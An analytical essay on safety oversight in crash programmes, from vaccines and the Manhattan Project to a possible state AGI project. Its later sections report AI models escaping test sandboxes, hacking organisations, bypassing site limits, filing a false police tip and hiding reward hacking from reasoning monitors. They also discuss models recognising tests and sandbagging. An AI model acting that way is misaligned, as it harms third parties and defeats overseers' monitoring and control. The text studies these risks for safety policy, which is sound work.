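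The table shows the first large federal commitments, made by August 2020. They came to about $11 billion, or 0.05 per cent of GDP.

| Developer | Type of vaccine | Commitment | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.5 billion | February 27, 2021 |
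| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 13, 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | None |

Half of the vaccines came too late to help in the first winter or never reached Americans. A manager trying to avoid waste would have backed fewer, and might have picked the wrong ones. Pfizer could ship doses two days after authorisation because manufacturing had started early.

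The government can't take credit for all the time saved. Moderna had begun its trials two months before Warp Speed existed, and Pfizer took no federal money for development, only an order for doses to be paid for on delivery. The rapid spread of the virus also sped up the trials, because researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough volunteers have caught the disease. The rollout was slower than planned, reaching about three million people by the end of December instead of the 20 million officials had hoped for.

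### The tests that stayed in place

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, published its main condition for a Covid-19 vaccine in June 2020, before the large trials began. The vaccine had to prevent at least half of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. Moderna's prevented about 94 per cent. Of the 196 volunteers who fell ill, 185 had received a placebo and 11 the vaccine.

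In October the FDA added that developers must monitor at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within six weeks. This practically ruled out an authorisation before the presidential election on November 3. White House officials delayed the guidance for about two weeks, but the FDA published it and kept to it.

Independent boards of doctors and statisticians watched the trials for signs of harm. When a British volunteer developed a neurological illness in September, AstraZeneca stopped its trials, and the American one didn't restart for almost seven weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused its trials for 11 days in October after a volunteer fell ill.

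Even a very large trial can miss a rare side effect. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, and a group that size could easily include no cases of a side effect that affects fewer than 1 in 7,000 people. In April 2021 officials suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, developed unusual blood clots. Doctors found this problem only because they kept looking for side effects after the vaccine was authorised.

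Haste did cause trouble in manufacturing. Workers at a contractor's factory in Baltimore mixed up ingredients for two vaccines and ruined up to 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the mistake, and the FDA hadn't yet authorised the factory, so none of those doses reached the public.

### The science that came before

Much of the scientific work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. By 2017 they had learned to hold the spike of a similar virus in the right shape by changing two of its amino acids. Messenger RNA carries the instructions cells use to make a protein, and other researchers had spent decades learning how to keep it from provoking a harmful reaction and how to deliver it in tiny droplets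 of fat. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design within three days.

Levin and Maas would say that the field was already on its runway. HIV vaccine research was not on its runway in 1984, when the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years and many billions of dollars later, there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

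### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller pointed out that a bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. It might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release energy and heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned.

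Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers their own laboratory.

Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, checked first and found the reaction extremely unlikely. In a 1982 interview quoted by the magazine Nautilus, he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Konopinski and others then studied the question more carefully.

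A fire spreads only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a version of the calculation that deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen would react. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains, in a comment reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), that the losses were always greater than the gains. But at the most dangerous temperature they were only about 1.6 times as great, which the physicists found uncomfortably close.

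No bomb could have heated enough air to start the fire. That would have required a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius at around 100 billion degrees. Heating it would have taken the energy from completely splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. In the first test bomb, only about a kilogram of plutonium split.

Some of the physicists were surer than others. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he was completely certain at the time of the first test and worried only that the bomb might not go off. Compton hadn't seen the calculations and was still uneasy in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him. In Horgan's account of that interview, Compton approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts give the figure as three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the higher figure implies an expected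 death toll of roughly 7,000. Bethe maintained that the chance was zero. Even the 1946 report ended by recommending more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people who did them badly wanted the bomb to work. He also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case for stopping and another to analyse the problem from scratch. Teller did ask for a fresh analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test but six years after the first atomic bombs went off. The physicist Gregory Breit and his group reached essentially the same conclusion.

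Ord's main evidence that the physicists could have been wrong is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15, because its scientists had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute nothing. An error of that size would have exceeded the 1.6-fold margin in the atmosphere calculation. It would have made little difference to the second argument, because the bomb's energy fell short by a factor of about a million. The physicists got the right answer, and Ord is less convincing about the danger than about the weakness of the review, which gave the Manhattan Project no good way to detect a wrong answer.

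### What the safe programmes had in common

Three features recur in these cases, though not in every one. Someone who wasn't working to the schedule could stop the work, the conditions for continuing were in writing, and managers spent extra money on parallel work to avoid skipping checks.

| Case | Who could stop the work | Written conditions | Parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | Rickover, who also ran the programme | Operator examinations, signed inspections | Prototype on land, second type of reactor |
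| SUBSAFE | Technical authority and safety office, as well as the manager | Certificates before and after sea trials | Little |
| Warp Speed | FDA; monitoring boards could recommend it | Effectiveness and two months' follow-up | Six vaccines, early manufacturing |
| Atmosphere check | Compton and Oppenheimer, who also ran the work | None known | None needed |

Only Warp Speed clearly had all three, and an earlier vaccine programme shows that they aren't enough. In 1954 investigators tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in an enormous trial, while a charity ordered $9 million of doses without waiting for the results. The government had the power to refuse a licence, but it granted one on the day the results came out, after a meeting of a few hours.

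Within weeks, vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had given children polio because it contained live virus. It paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. During the trial, each manufacturer had to make 11 safe batches in a row. The licence rules dropped this condition, and Cutter didn't report the batches that failed. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in Cutter's vaccine the year before, but her superiors never told the committee that recommended the licence.

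Authority to stop work is useless if the person who has it doesn't know about the problem. After the Apollo 1 fire NASA created an independent flight safety office, yet nobody invited a safety officer to the discussion of Challenger's seals the night before the launch. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing developed quickly to compete with Airbus. But during development Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and important officials at the agency didn't know about the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

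Written safety conditions fail when the managers they are meant to restrain can waive them, as NASA's managers did with the restriction on launches after seal damage. Safety work done alongside the main programme helps only if managers wait for its results. NASA was developing a better seal when Challenger flew with the old one, and the shipyard for the submarine Thresher tested joints on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship.

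Rickover would have expected this. He told Congress that an admiral whose ships kept breaking down had asked for a copy of one of the reactor programme's procedures, thinking it would solve his problem, but it didn't. Rickover believed each part of his system depended on all the others. If he was right, a government can't adopt only the convenient parts. Four cases are far too few to show which parts it could do without.

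It also helped that Rickover and the FDA knew roughly what could go wrong. Engineers knew that a reactor could lose its cooling, and could practise for that on land. The FDA knew from decades of experience with vaccines how long to watch for side effects. The physicists of 1942 couldn't safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they understood the forces between nuclei well enough to put an upper bound on the danger. Nobody could have written a safety condition against Castle Bravo's extra energy, because it came from a reaction the designers had left out of their calculations.

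## How a state programme would change the safety of AI development

Without a state programme, the leading AI companies would keep racing one another. In 2026 their race led to several accidents, some unusually frank reports about those accidents, and a few short pauses.

### The companies' record in 2026

In July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

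A state laboratory would also have to test its models for dangerous abilities, and its staff could make the same mistake as an outside partner that set up tests for Anthropic. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the partner had mistakenly left the tests connected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the people who set up the tests.

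OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a while. OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of risk in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system its engineers built that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test and alerts a person. Most of the paused training had resumed by September.

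In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on outside websites, in tests and in the company's everyday use. The company cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to the US government, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems. In one case, which Fortune covered that month, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the incident.

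Google described a training error in the same month. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch bad behaviour. In a small training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's longer safety report. References to cheating fell by 61 per cent, but signs of cheating in the answers rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty, references to cheating hardly changed, so the penalty was probably the cause. The error affected no released model, but it shows how a developer under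 pressure to fix bad behaviour could hide it instead.

Several safety staff left the companies. Axios lists OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. People change jobs for many reasons, so the departures alone are weak evidence, but Coxon's public explanation is more informative.

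### What classification would hide

A subsidised company could keep publishing reports like these, but a classified project mostly could not. The table is a rough guess at what would still be published.

| Disclosure | Who outside the developer could have found out | Likely result in a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face | The victim | Officials tell the victim, perhaps in confidence |
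| Claude's actions on other people's websites | The websites' owners, if they looked closely | Some cases come out without an explanation |
| Google's training error | Nobody | Secret |
| Safety staff resigning | Journalists and former colleagues | The public learns that they left but not why |

Reports of errors like Google's are the most useful kind to other developers, because any of them could make the same mistake without noticing. A government could release such a report without revealing a model or how to build one. But the official deciding what to release would have to understand that, and would gain nothing by publishing an embarrassing mistake.

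Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an accident. If both companies had worked in secret, Anthropic might not have looked until one of its victims complained. A merged project could pass such warnings between teams, as Rickover's engineers did with reactor faults, but only if its managers allowed it.

Companies also withhold information. In Fortune (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. The 2026 reports were largely voluntary, and outsiders cannot count the accidents that companies chose not to describe.

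### A model of racing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed mathematically why rivals neglect safety. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. The more safety work the winner has done, the lower the chance of a disaster for everyone.

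Suppose that doing all the safety work takes 12 months, and that a winner who does a quarter of it has a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Two teams race, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If one team is three months ahead and both know it, the leader will do three months of safety work, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If it did five months, the follower could do slightly less than two, finish first and still have some chance of a safe win. In general:

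share of safety work done = lead ÷ (time for all safety work × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival who builds AI safely. It is 0 if the team doesn't mind at all and 1 if the team considers losing as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the leader in the example could do six months of safety work, because the follower would sometimes rather lose to a safe rival than risk a disaster to win.

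The model's most surprising result is about what the teams know. The table shows the average danger if each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 24-month range.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 23% |

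Teams that know nothing do all the safety work because skipping some would lower their chance of winning safely. If one team skipped a month, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 54 per cent, but each win would carry an 8 per cent risk of disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49.6 per cent. When both teams know that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety can decide the race. However, the effect of extra information depends on the numbers assumed. If abilities vary over only 12 months, the three figures with enmity at 1 are 50, 67 and 67 per cent, so learning about the rival does not increase the danger.

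With six equally matched teams, say five American companies and one foreign rival, the leader is usually only slightly ahead and the average danger is 72 per cent. Merging the five companies leaves two teams and reduces the danger to 42 per cent, if the merged project is no better than an ordinary team. If it also works faster, it gains time for safety. Pooling saved about four months in the middle case estimated earlier, which would extend a three-month lead to seven and reduce the danger from 75 to 42 per cent. But if the foreign rival also sped up by four months, the lead would return to three months, and a badly managed merger could eliminate it.

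These percentages illustrate the model and aren't estimates of real risk. The model assumes that everyone knows which safety work is needed and that this work succeeds once it is done. Nobody can yet say either of these things about AI. The model also assumes that ignorant teams make unbiased guesses. But a government that assumes the worst about China, as the USCC commissioner Kuiken advises, will hurry as if the race were close, even if it isn't.

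### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar accept that merging Western projects would reduce racing between companies, but by less than the drop in the number of projects suggests. Teams inside one project can still compete for chips and promotion, and the government could regulate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Companies also learn from one another, as when Anthropic recently searched its records after OpenAI's accident.

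A merged project could widen or narrow the American lead over China. A wider lead would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But the merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or interfere with chip supplies from Taiwan. Davidson and Hadshar add that politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it harder to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

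A major objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no domestic competitor able to expose misconduct, and less reason to let the public use its best models. Someone inside the project could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize control of the government. Congress could require checks and balances, but the project's leaders might ignore them once they had enough power.

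Davidson and Hadshar conclude that one project would probably be worse than several, but that nobody should be confident either way. They would change their minds if, for instance, separate companies proved impossible to protect from theft. Their conclusion depends heavily on the belief that regulation can control racing between companies. American companies still operate largely under voluntary rules, which weakens this argument. But a government that can't regulate five companies may also struggle to restrain its own project.

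### Are the reasons for racing reasons not to race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Three dangers follow:

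- **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it. The advantage lasts only if abilities improve very quickly, which leaves little time to test the system.
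- **Loss of democracy.** Whoever controls such a system could also overpower the courts, Congress and the voters at home.

One view is that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which both would rather hold back together but each will race if it expects the other to. The proposed solution is an agreement that lets each side check that the other is complying.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who explicitly argues that AGI would give a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against someone who wants AGI for economic growth or expects a gradual military benefit, since a rival would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman's proposed solution is also weaker than their diagnosis, because they expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. AI companies now use the same kinds of chips, and often the same buildings, to train their best models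 and to serve customers.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that racing is dangerous but doubt that a preventive war is likely soon. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk a nuclear war to stop a rival from training software. They think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and that a conflict could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, which supports Chessen and Martell's worry that an American crash programme could start the race.

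A game-theory model gives a more precise answer to when both countries would pause. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make development safe. A simplified version shows how the choice works. Suppose the states are equally matched, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. If only one races and it always wins, its expected result is:

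0.85 − 0.15 × C

A state does better by racing alone than by joining a mutual pause if C is below about 2.3. Above that threshold, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, but each would still race if it expected its rival to race. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 1.3. A state can therefore make a pause more attractive by promising to share the benefits of winning, as well as by convincing its rival that the danger is real.

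The full model has four possible results: both states pause, both race, each will pause if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the weaker state gambles on catching up. The last result is a problem for a government that plans to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is rising and makes a joint pause more likely, though two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), leading staff at rival companies, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but no government has to act on it.

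### After Germany dropped out

In the race model, a leader without a rival does all the safety work. The Manhattan Project is a rough test of this, because its scientists had joined a race against Germany that turned out not to exist. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May.

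The project didn't slow down. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to save time than after the German surrender. Groves pushed to hold the first test before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, and it took place the day before they met. Joseph Rotblat, the scientist who had left the project in late 1944, later recalled hearing Groves say, months before the Strasbourg discovery, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

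Some scientists who stayed tried to change the plan. A committee in Chicago said in June 1945 that using the bomb without warning could start an arms race, and 70 scientists later signed a petition by Leo Szilard. Truman didn't see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a panel of four physicists advised the committee that discussed the bomb's use, but that they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding.

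The war with Japan makes this an imperfect test. It was still killing huge numbers of people, and many of the project's leaders believed the bomb could end it, so they had a reason to hurry that didn't depend on Germany. But nobody formally decided whether the new reason justified the same pace, and by then the factories were running and the bombs were nearly ready. A government that started an AGI project because of China could easily carry on for another reason if China fell behind or agreed to stop.

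### Better locks and an off switch

Protection against theft is the best safety argument for involving the state. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief could also remove its safeguards with further training. A country that stole a model could start using it almost at once, whereas Soviet engineers who had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to build factories to make the nuclear material.

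A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to keep their model weights from well-resourced states without government help. The government could help several companies without merging them into a single project, by vetting their staff, warning them about spies and setting security standards. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems to protect and more money for each. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large project would have many buildings and employees through which a spy could get in.

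Better security could also have prevented some of the accidents of 2026. Anthropic's test models reached real organisations through an internet connection that wasn't supposed to exist. A laboratory with no physical connection to outside networks would remove that route, but its staff would find it harder to test how a model behaves on the real internet.

The state's other advantage is the power to order a pause. A company that stops training has to worry that a rival will carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could remove that worry by applying the same stopping rules to everyone, but this is true only of domestic rivals. The government already has some of this power. PBS carried a report that Anthropic had disabled a new model after a White House security directive. Congress could give officials clearer legal authority to stop training at every company at once.

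### Fewer people looking for mistakes

Outsiders now check some of the companies' work. Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) with an independent review by METR. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing of whether the model could help with biological weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. The companies still control most of what these groups can see, so the testing is far from a full inspection.

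A classified project could admit some outside experts, but they would be few and might depend on the project for their security clearances. In a redacted risk report, Anthropic promised to show the hidden text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether each redaction was appropriate. As a possible compromise, a state could do the same with reviewers whom the project's managers couldn't choose or dismiss. Even these reviewers might become too loyal to the programme they oversee, as Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

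Safety research would suffer if the project kept it secret. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found signs that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent. Britain's AISI published similar results from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The findings are more convincing because they come from two separate groups. A secret project might have one team working on the question, with nobody outside able to repeat its experiments. A government could publish most of this research while keeping model weights and training methods secret, but it would need a rule that safety results must be published unless someone can show why they shouldn't be.

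Whistleblowers would have less protection too. US law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a researcher may struggle to prove that AI poses such a danger, because experts disagree about how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even with that protection, a researcher with a clearance could go to an inspector or to Congress but not to a newspaper.

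A worker who knows only part of the project may not realise there is anything to report. Saunders, writing about what he might have done if asked to join the Manhattan Project, warns that bias, missing information or deliberate manipulation can distort a person's judgement of the consequences. All three are harder to correct in a secret project.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run an AGI project, but proposes seven features to make one safer. Most of them have some precedent.

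| Feature | Closest precedent | Main weakness under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting danger, and channels for dissent | Emergency intelligence cables, nuclear regulators' dissent panels | Leaders can hear a warning and carry on |
| Pause rules | Workers' power to stop a Toyota production line | Long pauses need approval from people who want to finish |
| Board with binding authority | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Politicians can replace its members |
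| Auditors and a separate team to estimate risk | Inspectors general | Few people understand both auditing and AI |
| Division to track rivals and plan diplomacy | Alsos | Leaders may ignore good news about a rival |
| Research on checking international agreements | Nuclear inspections | Managers may starve it of staff and money |
| Limits on using AI to do AI research | None close | The limits give up a major source of speed |

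Under her pause rules, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them, would carry out the order. The person who asked for the pause might have an hour to write a justification, and a serious warning would reach the board within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

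A rule that lets staff pause work has good support from other industries, and Oak Ridge had a similar rule for its experiments by 1967. A short pause also costs little compared with the possible harm. If a $35 billion data centre lasts five years, an idle hour costs about $800,000 and an idle fortnight about $270 million. The hourly cost shouldn't trouble a government that is spending hundreds of billions. Managers would worry more about losing a fortnight to a rival, so the rule would probably work for pauses of up to an hour but come under great pressure during longer ones. Staff might also use it less if the first few pauses turned out to be false alarms and angered their managers.

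The board would approve each large training run and each new use of a model inside the project. Before every stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Risky decisions that would be hard to reverse would need more than a simple majority. These rules would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted a delay.

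Binding authority would make the board stronger than most of the bodies it is modelled on. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants, can demand information and an answer to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence, but President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, which shows how a president in a hurry might get round a binding vote. Congress would need to protect the board's members from dismissal as well as protect its powers, and the courts might not allow limits on dismissal.

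Hastings-Woodhouse would rather dissent went through a process that has to settle the dispute than into a suggestion box that leaders can ignore. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, an employee's technical objection goes to three reviewers, ideally experts from outside that person's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and can appeal. Such a process would have helped Bernice Eddy, whose warning about polio vaccine never reached the committee that needed it. It might not have helped the Challenger engineers, whose managers overruled them in one night, too quickly for a panel to meet.

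Reporting requirements have the best chance of being kept under a deadline because they take little time. In its first year, a US system for urgent intelligence cables cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The AGI project would report dangerous abilities in the same way, and would also test its models whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required tests after every doubling and Google's after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that means testing about every four months under OpenAI's rules and every ten under Google's.

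Her features create a conflict that no board could remove. She accepts that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that followed her rules faithfully might build an enormous laboratory that it was not permitted to use. Its leaders would then have to accept the delay or weaken the rules, and they would be strongly tempted to weaken them if they had promised to beat China by a certain date.

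### Hazards that testing can miss

Rickover could run a copy of a submarine's reactor on land and expect the one at sea to behave in much the same way, but AI developers can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. Leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, as Rendall and colleagues note. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Running more tests therefore helps only if some are realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

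Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of its safety tests. If the tests resemble real use, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar tasks. If it recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are useful evidence, and the failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests are almost no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Developers may also damage their best source of warnings without knowing it, as Google's training error suggests.

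The safeguards that worked in earlier programmes would be weaker for AI. The FDA knew what to measure in a vaccine trial, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether an advanced AI will follow its instructions outside a test. An independent board could still refuse approval, but it would often lack the evidence needed to justify granting it.

AI developers also can't wait until release to apply their strictest checks. A model can do harm while it is still in training or used only by its developer's staff, as several of the 2026 accidents showed. So Hastings-Woodhouse puts checkpoints before training begins, after its first stage, before any internal use and before each new permission.

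If a capable model copied itself to computers around the world, its developer might not be able to find every copy, let alone switch them all off. Radioactive waste from the accident at Mayak also spread far beyond the plant, reaching nearby villages, but it couldn't multiply, and officials could work out where the wind had carried it. Cutting a project off from outside networks would make a model much less likely to spread this way, but only until someone connected it to the outside world in order to use it.
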